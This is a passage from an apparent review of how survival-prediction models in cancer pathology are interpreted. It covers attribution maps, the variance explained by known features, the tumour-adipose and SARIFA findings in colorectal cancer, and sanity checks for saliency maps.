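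The liver maps also convert attention into percentile ranks, so the top tile on every slide scores close to 1. A slide where one tile has 20% of the total attention then looks much like a slide where all tiles have nearly equal weights. The pathologists could judge where the map was brightest but not how much more weight the model gave that tissue.

Some well-validated models have not had a comparable review of their highlighted regions. *Prediction of recurrence risk in endometrial cancer with multimodal deep learning* describes HECTOR, a model developed with 2,072 patients that had C-indices of 0.828 and 0.815 in two outside test sets. The paper examines which tissue features and gene changes were associated with the model's low-, intermediate- and high-risk groups. These associations describe the patients in each group but don't show which part of a slide produced a score.

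The kidney cancer study by Krishnamoorthy and Pal applied Integrated Gradients to survival, but its C-index was 0.760 in cross-validation and only 0.629 in an outside cohort, where the model was tested without CT scans. A review of its maps would therefore describe a model whose performance in other cohorts is still uncertain.

### Conflicts over necrosis, immune cells and fat

**Necrosis** has an established link to worse survival. The top tiles in the lymph node study and the red regions in pancreatic cancer are consistent with that link, but Jiang and colleagues found a smaller share of necrotic cells in the high-attention tiles of high-risk patients. In the Turku model, necrotic areas were mostly blue.

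These results may conflict less than they seem to. HoVer-Net counts nuclei, and necrotic tissue is largely debris with few intact nuclei, so a large necrotic area can yield a low count of necrotic cells. The blue areas in Le's maps mean that necrosis got little attention, not that it lowered the predicted risk. A model may also rely less on necrosis when it can predict the same outcome from the poorly differentiated tumour nearby. A fairer test would use slides with a measured necrotic area and an attribution method that shows whether each tile raises or lowers the predicted risk.

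The findings on **immune cells** are harder to reconcile. In colorectal cancer, lymphocytes usually go with a favourable prediction, which agrees with what pathologists already know. Chen and colleagues report the same in pancreatic cancer, although a passage in their discussion contradicts this. But in gastric and breast cancer, researchers link dense lymphocytes or inflammation to high risk.

The gastric result could come from misinterpreting attention weights. The breast result doesn't have this problem, because Shamai and colleagues compared cases with high and low scores. The breast result could reflect a real difference between cancers. The favourable effect of lymphocytes is clearest in triple-negative breast cancer, but the patients in this study had hormone receptor-positive tumours, where inflammation often accompanies higher grade. The gene test might also give high scores to inflamed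 tumours for reasons that have little to do with the inflammation itself.

The type of immune cell also matters. In the top tiles of patients predicted to survive, Le found mostly neutrophils and other cells of acute inflammation, rather than the lymphocytes that pathologists usually count. Many neutrophils also appeared in patients whom the model wrongly predicted to survive, and Le suggests that the model had learned a simple link between inflammation and good outcome. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues found more neutrophils in their high-risk patients in a single-cell analysis of 21 tumours. Reporting only "inflammation" could hide this disagreement.

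**Fat** on a slide can be normal tissue or, if it contains tumour cells, a sign of deep invasion. Zhang and colleagues list "adipocyte infiltration" among the top features of patients without node spread. Le found that the top tiles of patients predicted to die often lay in fat around the bowel that the tumour had invaded, while the model gave benign fat little weight. Reviewers would therefore have to record whether a tile labelled "fat" also contains tumour cells.

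The table groups the findings by whether they were linked to higher or lower risk. Higher risk means predicted lymph node spread in the study by Zhang and colleagues, and a high gene score in the studies by Nguyen and colleagues and Shamai and colleagues.

| Feature in highlighted tissue | Linked to higher risk | Linked to lower risk | Little weight in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly differentiated tumour or high grade | Zhang and colleagues; Jiang and colleagues; Le; Shamai and colleagues | None | None |
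| Well-formed glands | None | Zhang and colleagues; Le | None |
| Abundant or desmoplastic stroma | Zhang and colleagues; Jiang and colleagues; Le; Chen and colleagues | None | Shamai and colleagues |
| Necrosis | Zhang and colleagues; Chen and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues, by share of cells | Le |
| Lymphocytes or unspecified inflammation | Nguyen and colleagues, from unsigned attention; Shamai and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues; Jiang and colleagues; Chen and colleagues, in their results section | None |
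| Neutrophils | Jiang and colleagues, in one mapped sample | Le | None |
| Fat invaded by tumour | Le | None | None |
| Fat cells, with or without tumour | None | Zhang and colleagues | Le, for benign fat |

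## How much of a risk score do known features explain?

Finding poorly differentiated tumour in the brightest tiles of an attribution map does not show how much of the patient's score depends on it. Researchers can approach that question without a map by measuring how closely many patients' risk scores correlate with what pathologists recorded about the same tumours. If a score only restated tumour grade, patients with the same grade would have almost the same score.

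This test avoids some problems of tile reviews. Many of the features come from routine pathology reports, so no map could have influenced the pathologist. Each patient counts once, so similar tiles from one tumour can't inflate the evidence. But the test compares whole patients, so it can show which features accompany a high score but not which tissue produced it.

### Explained variance

The usual summary is R-squared (R²), the share of the variation in scores that the recorded features account for. Researchers fit a regression that predicts each patient's score from the features. They then compare its errors with the errors they would make by guessing the average score for everyone:

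R² = 1 − Σ(sᵢ − ŝᵢ)² / Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²

Here sᵢ is a patient's score, ŝᵢ the regression's prediction and s̄ the average score.

Suppose a model gives risk scores of −0.5 and 1.5 to two patients whose tumours touch fat, and −1.5 and 0.5 to two whose tumours don't. The four scores average 0, and their squared distances from that average add up to 5. The two groups average 0.5 and −0.5, and each score is 1 away from its group's average, so the squared errors add up to 4. Fat contact therefore explains only 20% of the variation in scores (R² = 1 − 4/5 = 0.2), although patients with it score one point higher on average.

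### More than 4,000 colorectal cancers

Reitsam and colleagues ran this kind of test on four cohorts: 2,281 patients from southwestern Germany, 1,395 from Australia, 533 from TCGA and 159 from a hospital in Düsseldorf. The first cohort includes the patients used to train the model, so the other three are a fairer test.

High grade, deep invasion and cancer in the lymph nodes were associated with higher scores in almost all the cohorts, as were vascular and perineural invasion in the Australian cohort. Mucinous tumours, which produce a lot of mucus, scored no higher than others.

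The link with lymph nodes shows a limit of the test. The model received slides of the primary tumour, not of the nodes, so it must have used something in the primary tumour that tends to accompany spread. For any other feature that correlates with the score, the model could likewise have used something that accompanies the feature rather than the feature itself.

The researchers also reviewed the 20 highest-scoring and 20 lowest-scoring tumours in each cohort, 160 in all. High-grade budding, high tumour grade and direct contact between tumour and fat cells at the invading edge were all far more common among the high scorers (p < 0.0001 for each). Four of the high scorers contained signet-ring cells and three had a micropapillary growth pattern, both of which are rare, aggressive forms of the disease.

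Comparing only the patients with the highest and lowest scores makes the link between a feature and the score look stronger than it is among ordinary patients. Suppose that 25% of tumours have a feature, and that its underlying severity has a correlation of 0.3 with the score (an R² of only 0.09). If severity and score both follow a bell curve, about 33% of patients in the upper half of the scores would have the feature, against 17% in the lower half. Among the top and bottom 20 of 2,281 patients, the figures would be about 56% and 6%.

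The design is still a good way to detect a link. *How to Enhance the Power to Detect Brain–Behavior Correlations With Limited Resources*, a methods paper from brain research, explains that sampling extreme groups inflates real correlations, but a true correlation of zero still averages zero. In *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, standardised effect sizes rose by a median factor of 1.4 when participants were chosen to vary more. The small p-values from the 160 tumours are therefore good evidence that the links exist, but they don't measure how much of the score the features explain.

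The lowest-scoring tumours were also often early cancers, some with remains of the benign growth they developed from. The review therefore partly compared early tumours with advanced ones, which differ in budding, grade and fat contact regardless of their risk score.

### Fat contact, stage and lymph nodes together

Reitsam and colleagues tested how much of the risk score several features explain together by fitting two regressions to 349 patients from TCGA and Düsseldorf. One predicted the score itself and the other predicted whether the patient was in the high-risk group.

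| Feature | Average change in score | Odds ratio for the high-risk group (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contact between tumour and fat cells | +1.15 | 8.44 (4.46 to 17.2) |
| Cancer in the lymph nodes | +0.215 | 1.58 (0.96 to 2.61) |
| Deep invasion (stage T3 or T4) | +0.133, not significant | 0.77 (0.44 to 1.36) |

The three features explained 29.6% of the variation in scores. Predicting a patient's score from them, rather than guessing the average, would reduce the typical error by only about 16%. Most of the explained variation seems to come from fat contact, which isn't in the standard pathology report. Depth of invasion added little once the regression included fat contact, probably because a tumour usually reaches fat only after growing through the muscle of the bowel wall.

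An odds ratio of 8.44 suggests a closer link than this, but both figures can be right. Suppose 20 of 100 patients have fat contact, and 17 of those 20 are in the high-risk group, compared with 32 of the other 80. The odds of being high-risk are 17 to 3 with fat contact and 32 to 48 without it, which gives an odds ratio of 8.5. Yet 32 of the 49 high-risk patients have no fat contact, so some other feature must have raised their scores. In the real data, all three features together separated high-risk from low-risk patients with an AUROC of 0.689.

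The regression omitted grade and budding, although both had differed clearly between the extremes. The researchers had no reliable grades for TCGA. The 29.6% therefore reflects only the three features included, and a fuller list would probably explain more.

### Necrosis and stroma

In their abstract, Reitsam and colleagues list the percentage of necrosis alongside grade, lymph node spread and budding as features positively associated with the score. The evidence for necrosis is much weaker than for the others. It comes from 107 Düsseldorf patients in whom an earlier study had measured the share of each tissue type, and the correlation had a p-value of 0.038.

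Because the researchers tested several tissue types, they also calculated q-values, which account for the number of tests. Their method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, apparently four. Necrosis had a q-value of 0.150, well above the usual limit of 0.05, and in the results section they call the finding only a trend. With 107 patients, the p-value of 0.038 for necrosis corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2, so even if the link is real, necrosis would explain only about 4% of the variation in scores.

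The share of stroma was not significantly associated with the score. This is surprising because reviewers of attention maps in colorectal cancer have repeatedly found abundant stroma in high-risk patients. Those models shared an encoder that this one doesn't use, so the importance of stroma may depend on the model. But a study of 107 patients would miss a true correlation of 0.2 nearly half the time. The study also measured only the amount of stroma, and Le's thesis suggests that its type matters too, because the stroma highlighted there was loose and immature.

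### Differences by race

Reitsam and colleagues also compared the scores of racial groups in TCGA. Black or African American patients were in the high-risk group more often than expected (p = 0.015), while white patients were the most evenly divided between the high-risk and low-risk groups. Some of the racial groups were small. The researchers call the difference disproportionate in the results and slight in the discussion.

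The comparison didn't adjust for stage or other features, so the Black patients in this collection may have had more advanced tumours, or the model, trained on patients from one German region, may overestimate their risk. Comparing the survival of Black and white patients with the same score would help distinguish these explanations. If the Black patients lived longer, the score would be overestimating their risk. The researchers call for more diverse training data.

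### Two hundred kinds of tissue

Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues at Google Health and the Medical University of Graz had tried to explain a score in this way five years earlier, in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021). They trained a model on patients with stage II or III disease and tested it on 1,239 other patients from the same period and 738 more recent ones. It predicted death from colorectal cancer within five years with AUROCs of 0.698 and 0.686, respectively.

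In both test sets, age, sex, grade, depth of invasion, lymph node category, surgical margins, and lymphatic and venous invasion together explained only 18% of the variation in scores. According to the study's preprint, *Interpretable Survival Prediction for Colorectal Cancer using Deep Learning* (2020), the score's correlation in the first test set was 0.36 with lymph node category, 0.22 with grade and 0.18 with depth. Among stage II patients, who by definition have no cancer in the nodes, the correlations with grade and depth were only 0.13 and 0.07.

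We can learn little about known features in general from the 18% figure, because many of them were missing. The team had no data on budding, lymphocytes or microsatellite instability (a sign of faulty DNA repair) for the regression. They also did not re-examine the slides for lymphovascular invasion, so the reports may have missed some cases.

The researchers then looked for features in the images themselves. They computed an embedding of each tile using a network that had learned to judge visual similarity from ordinary photographs. They grouped 100,000 tumour tiles from the training patients into 200 clusters of similar-looking tiles, assigned every tile in the test sets to the nearest cluster, and calculated the percentage of each patient's tumour in each cluster. These 200 percentages explained 73% of the variation in risk scores in the first test set and 80% in the second. Ten clusters,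 chosen to explain as much of the variation as possible, explained 57% and 61%.

Some of that success comes from the model's design. It averages each feature over a patient's tiles and takes a weighted sum of the averages, so the patient's score is in effect the average of the tiles' scores. If all tiles in a cluster had the same score, the 200 percentages would determine the patient's score exactly, whatever the clusters looked like. A high R² therefore shows that the clusters separate high-scoring from low-scoring tissue, but not that anyone understands what they contain.

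A regression with 200 inputs can also fit the scores of a few hundred patients partly by chance. In the second test set, 200 random percentages would produce an expected R² of about 0.27. Wulczyn and colleagues used adjusted R², which corrects for this. But they fitted and evaluated the regression on the same patients, so it would probably predict new patients' scores somewhat less well.

### What the ten clusters contained

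Pathologists who did not know the scores or outcomes described typical tiles from each of the ten clusters. Three of the four risk-raising clusters contained small groups of moderate- to high-grade tumour cells, and the fourth was mostly stroma. The risk-lowering clusters mostly contained lower-grade tumour that still formed glands or tubes. Much of what the clusters explained was therefore close to features pathologists already use, although the regression on the clinical record had barely captured them.

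The highest-scoring cluster contained small groups of moderately to poorly differentiated tumour cells next to fat cells, which the team named the tumour-adipose feature. The feature's share of the tumour predicted survival almost as well as the whole model in the second test set (AUROC 0.682 against 0.686). The gap was wider in the first test set (0.661 against 0.698). The feature can't account for the whole score, though, because half of the stage II patients in the first test set and 38% in the second had none of it.

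The model still had AUROCs of 0.697 and 0.654 when the analysis included only patients at stage T3, who all share the same depth category. This suggests that the model was not only measuring how deep the tumour had grown.

One of the ten clusters consisted of out-of-focus regions, mostly of low-grade tumour, and its tiles had among the lowest scores. The low-grade tumour may have lowered the scores, but blur also hides irregular nuclei, which could make a dangerous tumour look harmless. The cluster was significantly associated with the patient's score in the first test set but not in the second (p = 0.187).

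The team also had pathologists mark known features on 161 slides and compared the scores of the tiles.

| Tissue in the tile | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tumour-adipose feature | 2.76 |
| Lymphovascular invasion | 1.03 |
| Perineural invasion | 0.75 |
| Budding inside the tumour | 0.33 |
| Budding at the tumour's edge | 0.10 |
| Other tumour | −0.46 |
| Out-of-focus, mostly low-grade tumour | −0.86 |
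| Polyp | −0.86 |

Every known sign of poor prognosis scored higher than ordinary tumour, but all scored far below the tumour-adipose feature. Budding at the edge scored only slightly above zero, whereas Reitsam and colleagues found it strongly linked to the highest scores. The two results come from different models, and the first covers all tiles with budding, while theirs covers only the patients with the most extreme scores.

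These tiles are 512 micrometres wide, with about 20 times the area of the tiles Kather and colleagues used. An invaded vessel fills only a small part of such a tile, so the high average for lymphovascular invasion may come partly from the surrounding tumour. The average also has a wide 95% interval (0.33 to 1.95).

### Starting from named concepts

In *SAGE*, Lamane, Diab and colleagues (2026) chose their concepts first, rather than finding clusters and naming them afterwards. A pathologist helped them compile 25 concepts, including necrosis, lymphocytes, fat cells and poor differentiation. They then used CONCH, a model trained on tissue images and their captions, to measure how similar each tile is to each concept.

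For each patient, SAGE multiplies a tile's similarity to a concept by the tile's attention weight and adds up the results:

Sⱼ = a₁s₁ⱼ + a₂s₂ⱼ + … + aₙsₙⱼ

where aᵢ is the attention weight of tile i and sᵢⱼ its similarity to concept j. The researchers then calculate the correlation between Sⱼ and predicted survival across all patients, which supplies the direction that attention weights lack.

Across seven cancer types in TCGA, necrosis had the strongest average link to shorter predicted survival. "Epithelial cells" had the strongest link to longer predicted survival, which the researchers explain as a sign of normal tissue. That is uncertain, because carcinoma cells are also epithelial and the concept may partly measure how well the tumour still forms glands. Hypercellularity (crowded cells) is also ambiguous. It was linked to longer predicted survival, and its typical tiles showed dense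 immune cells rather than dense tumour.

The clearest results came from clear cell kidney cancer, where the correlation with longer predicted survival was 0.83 for endothelial cells and 0.47 for the growth of new blood vessels. This fits earlier evidence that kidney cancers with active vessel growth have a better outlook. Squaring 0.83 gives 0.69, so the endothelial cell concept shares about 69% of the variation in how patients rank by predicted survival.

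But the correlations had the same general pattern when Lamane and colleagues ignored the model's attention and gave every tile equal weight. Attention strengthened 75% of the 175 correlations, and the average increase across all 175 was 0.07. SAGE therefore mostly describes which tissue is common in patients with good or bad predictions, and shows little about which tissue the model concentrated on. With 175 tests at the 5% level, about nine would be significant by chance.

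The researchers also trained a survival model on the similarities alone. Its average C-index was 0.625, the same as the model trained on full embeddings. They interpret this as evidence that the 25 concepts capture the prognostic signal. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model received 22 similarities for each concept, one per phrasing, or 550 numbers per tile. Small differences between phrasings may carry information that none of the 25 names describes. Two models with the same C-index can also rank individual patients quite differently.

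The results also depend on the underlying models. With a second image-and-text model, MUSK, the C-index of the similarity-only version fell from 0.760 to 0.595 in kidney cancer. When Lamane and colleagues applied SAGE to a survival model with a different encoder, the order of the concepts was almost the same in kidney cancer (correlation 0.98) but not in breast cancer (0.31). They describe the associations as hypotheses, not causes.

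### What could the rest be?

How much of a score remains unexplained depends on the patients as well as the model. In *End-to-end prediction of clinical outcomes in head and neck squamous cell carcinoma*, the correlation between tumour stage and a score for distant spread ranged from 0.22 to 0.65 across the test cohorts. Squaring these correlations shows that stage explained between 5% and 42% of the variation in the score. Stage can explain more of the variation in a cohort with a wide mix of early and late tumours. Some of the unexplained variation is noise, as in Le's study, where three pieces of one patient's slide got quite different predictions.

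**Finer measurement of known features** could account for a large part of the variation that pathology reports leave unexplained. A pathologist may record grade as low or high, while a model can respond to every degree in between. Suppose a continuous measure of gland loss explains 50% of the variation in a score, and pathologists call the worst quarter of tumours high grade. The two categories would then explain only about 27%. If the recorded grades shared 70% of their variation with the true ones, the figure would fall to about 19%.

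In *Deep learning from routine histology improves risk stratification for biochemical recurrence*, Grisi, Faryna and colleagues (2026) used occlusion to find the tiles that most influenced a prostate cancer risk score, then had a pathologist describe groups of them. Large cribriform glands and single-cell tumour raised the score, as expected. But some groups of tiles showing Gleason pattern 4, which is considered adverse, lowered it. The model seems to separate tumours that receive the same standard grade.

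**New biology** is the most interesting possibility. A feature can move from the unexplained part of a score to the explained part, as fat contact did. It was missing from the clinical record of Wulczyn and colleagues, but five years later it was the strongest predictor in the regression of Reitsam and colleagues. Reitsam and colleagues also tested whether subtypes based on gene activity explained the scores in TCGA, and found no significant link. In the prostate study, one risk-raising group of tiles contained little or no cancer and consisted mainly of muscle and fibrous tissue. Grisi and colleagues suggest that the surrounding tissue carries information that current risk scores ignore, but this analysis relied on one pathologist and 100 patients from a single hospital.

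**Artefact** is harder to exclude, because a model can respond to blur, staining or the way a surgeon removed the tissue. In *Explainable histomorphology-based survival prediction of glioblastoma, IDH-wildtype* (Redlich, Feuerhake and colleagues, 2026), three neuropathologists sorted the patterns that a brain-tumour model relied on. Some were established signs of prognosis, while others were unexpected and may reflect differences in surgery.

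Researchers can also test whether the unexplained part of the score predicts outcome by putting the score and the known features into one survival model. When Wulczyn and colleagues did this, the score was still predictive, with adjusted hazard ratios of 1.54 and 1.42 per standard deviation. The unexplained 82% was therefore not all noise, although budding or lymphocytes could account for some of the score's added predictive value.

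In the prostate study, how much the risk score added to known features varied between cohorts. The researchers adjusted for CAPRA-S, a standard risk score that combines clinical and pathological findings. After this adjustment, their score based on the encoder Virchow2 still added prognostic information in a cohort from Cologne (hazard ratio 1.52, p < 0.001). It added no detectable information in a Brazilian cohort (hazard ratio 1.02, p = 0.754), although it predicted recurrence there on its own with a C-index of 0.707. A score from a smaller encoder, trained only on prostate tissue, did add information in the Brazilian cohort (hazard ratio 1.21, p = 0.008).

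## Can pathologists learn a feature that the model found first?

If pathologists don't recognise anything in the tissue behind a high risk score, the model may have responded to an artefact or to a feature that nobody has described yet. The list of known prognostic features is incomplete because it contains only what people have noticed, defined and linked to survival. For example, tumour cells beside fat were not on the list for colorectal cancer before 2021. An attribution map can highlight them in the same colour as artefacts such as blur and pen ink.

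To show that a mismatch between an attribution map and known features reveals a new prognostic feature, researchers first have to describe the tissue precisely enough for other pathologists to find it. Those pathologists then have to agree with each other when they use the description to score slides without the model's help. Finally, their scores have to predict outcome in new patients, even after adjustment for stage and other known features.

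### Learning to recognise the tumour-adipose feature

The tumour-adipose feature, which came from a cluster of similar-looking tiles, has gone through all these steps. In *Interpretable Survival Prediction for Colorectal Cancer using Deep Learning*, two pathologists and three other researchers, all authors of the study, tested whether people could learn it. Each studied 50 example tiles, practised on 50 more with feedback, and then classified 200 new tiles. Half of the new tiles came from the cluster, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The pathologists classified 87.0% and 90.5% of the tiles correctly, and the others 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%.

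An answer counted as correct if it matched the clustering software's label, so these figures measure how well people reproduced the software's sorting. The two pathologists agreed with each other on 93.5% of tiles, more often than either agreed with the software. They probably shared an idea of the feature that differed slightly from the cluster, which can include tiles without tumour cells close to fat.

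The test was also easier than routine work, in which a pathologist has to search whole slides for a feature and then decide how much of it there is.

### Scoring it in 258 new patients

L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, tested the feature in 258 patients with stage II or III colon cancer from 2013 to 2015 at a hospital in Monza, Italy. The model had learned from patients in Graz, Austria. Two pathologists with 8 and 12 years of experience in gut pathology studied the published example tiles and practised together on archived cases from their own hospital. They then separately examined every tumour slide under an ordinary microscope, without knowing the patients' outcomes. They scored the feature as absent, unifocal (one place), multifocal (several places) or widespread, and settled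 disagreements together.

The feature was present in 120 cases. The pathologists' initial scores matched in 72% of cases across the four categories. When the categories were reduced to widespread and everything else, they agreed in 90%, with a kappa of 0.69 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.80). Kappa is lower than the raw agreement because it corrects for chance, and the readers would often have agreed by chance because most cases were not widespread.

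L'Imperio and colleagues compare this with published kappas of 0.23 to 0.28 for lymphovascular invasion and 0.41 to 0.93 for tumour budding. But their own readers had trained together, so pathologists from different hospitals might agree less.

After adjustment for stage, the hazard ratio for death from any cause was 1.55 (95% interval 1.07 to 2.25) for the 94 patients in whom the feature was multifocal or widespread, compared with the other 164. The researchers had decided beforehand to include in the comparison group the 26 patients who had the feature in only one place, although the earlier count of 120 patients with the feature includes them.

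| Amount of the feature | Patients | Hazard ratio, death from any cause (95% interval) | Hazard ratio, death from colorectal cancer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 138 | 1 (reference) | 1 (reference) |
| Unifocal | 26 | 0.91 (0.46 to 1.78) | 0.62 (0.14 to 2.73) |
| Multifocal | 31 | 1.00 (0.55 to 1.84) | 0.79 (0.23 to 2.74) |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 (1.23 to 2.85) | 2.29 (1.09 to 4.70) |

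Only widespread involvement was associated with a higher risk. After four years, 34 of the 63 patients with widespread involvement had died (54%), compared with 60 of the other 195 (31%). The intervals for the two middle groups are too wide to rule out a moderate effect.

The evidence is weaker for deaths from the cancer itself, of which there were only 36. The hazard ratio for the feature's presence was 1.86, but the confidence interval ran from 0.95 to 3.62 (p = 0.07). The researchers had sized the study assuming a hazard ratio of 2.5, so it was too small to detect a weaker link reliably.

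Widespread involvement still predicted death from any cause after adjustment for age, sex, stage, grade, tumour type, lymphovascular invasion and location (hazard ratio 1.79). Grade and lymphovascular invasion did not predict death in the same analysis. The adjustment did not include tumour budding, so the feature may partly be a proxy for it.

The study was retrospective, with one hospital and two readers. The survival analysis used the scores the readers had agreed on, and a single pathologist's scores might predict less well. The plan to compare different amounts of the feature drew on pilot data from 200 cases, and it's unclear from the article whether those patients were among the 258. If they were, the result for widespread involvement is less independent than it looks.

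### Pathologists had found something similar

In the same year that the model led researchers to the tumour-adipose feature, pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, described a similar feature that they had noticed themselves. Martin, Grosser and colleagues (2021), in *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA)*, named it after areas at the tumour's invading edge where the surrounding stroma has not reacted. A tumour is SARIFA-positive if at least one tumour gland, or a group of at least five tumour cells, directly touches fat cells at this edge, with no inflammation or new fibrous tissue in between. The five-cell minimum distinguishes SARIFA from tumour budding. Because one such area is enough, pathologists don't have to estimate an amount. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.87 and 0.77 in the two patient groups, and patients with SARIFA-positive tumours had worse survival.

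The two features overlap but are not the same. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, examined the Graz study's published tiles. SARIFA was visible in 117 of 175 tumour-adipose tiles (66.9%), including all 25 most typical of the cluster. In many of the others, a strip of stroma or inflammation separated the tumour from the fat. In some, only mucus touched the fat, or the apparent tumour cells were inflammatory cells or clusters of nerve cells.

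None of the 125 comparison tiles showed SARIFA, but this is less impressive than it sounds because they were random tumour tiles, many of which probably contained little or no fat. The article also doesn't mention hiding the tiles' labels from the two readers, who had both worked on SARIFA before.

Next, the same two pathologists looked for the tumour-adipose feature in colorectal cancers from TCGA. Of 138 SARIFA-negative tumours, 45 had tumour cells near fat but not touching it. These 45 patients did not have significantly worse survival than the other 93, which suggests that most of the risk comes from direct contact. But the groups were small, and the 45 patients showed a weak trend towards shorter overall survival (p = 0.22). There is also no rule for how close counts as "near". Even when judging direct contact, the pathologists disagreed most often about whether a thin rim of stroma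 separated the tumour from the fat.

This may help explain a difference between the two scoring systems. A tumour is SARIFA-positive if it directly touches fat in even one place, while patients in Monza with the tumour-adipose feature in one place had no detectable extra risk. In some of those patients, the tumour may have been close to fat without touching it. The Monza groups may also have been too small for a difference in risk to be detectable.

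The independent route is valuable mainly because the two groups were open to different mistakes. A model can learn the quirks of one hospital's slides, while a pathologist can overrate a feature that fits a favourite theory. These mistakes are unlikely to lead to the same small area of tissue. The comparison itself was not independent, because people who had worked on each feature, including Wulczyn and L'Imperio, co-authored it.

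The human definition can also help researchers improve the model's version by separating direct contact with fat from closeness to it. Neither version explains why contact with fat is associated with worse survival. Reitsam and colleagues found higher activity of two genes for handling fats, FABP4 and CD36, in TCGA tumours with the tumour-adipose feature. But these genes are also highly active in fat cells, so a sample that happens to include more fat could give the same result.

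### Replications in 2025 and 2026

Most of the later evidence concerns SARIFA. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, pooled the published survival results adjusted for other features. SARIFA-positive patients had a hazard ratio of 1.77 for death from their cancer (95% interval 1.55 to 2.01; seven cohorts, 5,932 patients) and 1.53 for death from any cause (1.39 to 1.68; five cohorts, 4,545 patients). The cohorts gave similar results, although the share of SARIFA-positive tumours varied widely.

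Two of the largest studies show how well the feature holds up beside others.

- Tapiainen, Sirniö and colleagues (2025), in *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA), tumour immune microenvironment, and survival*, studied 1,876 Finnish patients in two cohorts. The hazard ratios for death from the cancer were 1.75 and 2.09. Eight investigators reached an average kappa of 0.80, which goes some way towards answering the worry about having only two readers. In their fully adjusted models, SARIFA still predicted survival and budding no longer did.
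- Foersch, Harb and colleagues (2025), in *Stroma areactive invasion front areas (SARIFA) in 1,298 pT3/pT4 colorectal cancers*, included only tumours that had grown through the muscle of the bowel wall. Depth alone therefore can't explain their result, which was that SARIFA predicted worse survival independently of the established features. It did so within each category of grade and budding.

*Prognostic and Predictive Value of SARIFA-status Within Molecular Subgroups of Colorectal Cancer* (Reitsam, Offermans and colleagues, 2025) found the link between SARIFA status and survival in most molecular subgroups of the Netherlands Cohort Study, but not in tumours with faulty DNA repair and no mutation in the cancer gene BRAF. In the same cohort, chemotherapy after surgery seemed to help SARIFA-positive patients more than SARIFA-negative ones, but the difference was not statistically significant,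 so it is too early to choose treatment this way.

Every study in the meta-analysis was retrospective, and there were too few to check whether unfavourable results had gone unpublished. One author searched a single database, and two of the four authors had helped to develop SARIFA. Foersch and colleagues want pathologists to include SARIFA in their reports now, whereas the meta-analysis recommends prospective studies to establish whether it is useful in the clinic.

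The tumour-adipose feature has much less support. Reitsam and colleagues found in 2024 that TCGA patients with the feature had worse survival, but they didn't adjust for stage. They also counted every SARIFA-positive tumour as having the feature, and these tumours made up 69 of the 114 positive cases. As of December 2026, no other cohort in which pathologists scored the feature by eye seems to have been published. Pathologists who want to use the discovery therefore have better evidence for SARIFA, the version that came from human observation.

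### Necrosis in liver cancer

Clustering, not attribution maps, led the researchers to the tumour-adipose feature. *Learning from deep learning* (Wulczyn and Liu, 2023), a Google blog post about the project, explains that common interpretability techniques were hard to apply to the model and gave no clear insights. An attribution map might have highlighted the same tiles, but someone would still have had to notice what they had in common across hundreds of patients.

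PathFinder, a system for liver cancer, is a closer test of what attribution can contribute. According to the abstract of "Deep learning supported discovery of biomarkers" (2023), from Lingjie Kong's group at Tsinghua University, it combines the locations of different tissue types on the slide with attribution methods. The results led the researchers to the spatial distribution of necrosis. They turned this into two indicators that a pathologist could use without the model: the necrotic fraction of the area, and how the necrosis is distributed in the tumour.

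The researchers then tested the indicators against patient outcomes, using criteria from REMARK, the reporting recommendations for tumour-marker studies. Inside Precision Medicine reports that they used two datasets, the TCGA liver cancers and patients from a Beijing hospital. If they also used one of these datasets to find the indicators, only the other provides a test in new patients. An outcome test also does not show that pathologists would measure the necrosis consistently, which was a central question in Monza.

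PathFinder's discovery is also different because it drew attention to a feature that doctors already knew about, necrosis in liver cancer, but rarely used to predict outcome. The method starts from tissue types, so whatever it highlights already has a name. But this also makes it harder to find features for which pathologists have no category, such as a particular arrangement of tumour and fat.

A separate liver model also pointed to necrosis. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable attention‑enhanced heuristic paradigm for multi‑view prognostic risk score development*, sorted tiles into six tissue categories and found that attention in high-risk patients concentrated at the junctions of necrosis, lymphocytes and tumour. They built a new score around these three tissues, which had a hazard ratio of 2.34 for recurrence or death (95% interval 1.58 to 3.47) in 341 TCGA patients. The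 score also includes features that a network extracted from the whole slide, so this result doesn't show that the junctions themselves predict outcome. To test that, pathologists would need to score the junctions by eye in new patients, as pathologists in Monza did with tumour and fat.

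## Does the map show what the model really used?

A pathologist can judge whether the highlighted tissue matters in cancer, but not whether the model relied on it. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. The researchers pasted a blue square, 768 micrometres wide, onto every cancer-free slide in a public collection of lymph node slides, to imitate a mark from a pathologist's pen. A model trained on these slides classified the test slides perfectly, and its attention map highlighted the metastases, as a pathologist would expect. But when the researchers removed the tumour tiles, the predictions didn't change. The model was responding to the blue squares and classified any slide without one as cancerous.

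Nobody could have found this fault by studying the map, because the model's decision on a cancerous slide depended on something the slide lacked. Researchers therefore have to test faithfulness by changing the model's weights or input and recording what happens.

### Randomising the weights

A map should at least depend on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a test of this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They computed a map for a trained image classifier, replaced the weights of its last layer with random numbers and computed the map again. They then randomised the remaining layers one at a time, working back from the last, until the whole network was random. At each stage they measured how similar the new map was to the original. Randomising the last layer is enough to ruin the predictions, so a map that shows what drove the original predictions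 should change.

When the upper layers were random, maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a method known for its crisp outlines, stayed much the same. Guided Backpropagation behaved roughly like an edge detector, tracing whatever shapes the picture contained. According to the study, the input's own shapes can also dominate the map when a method multiplies gradients by the input, as Integrated Gradients does.

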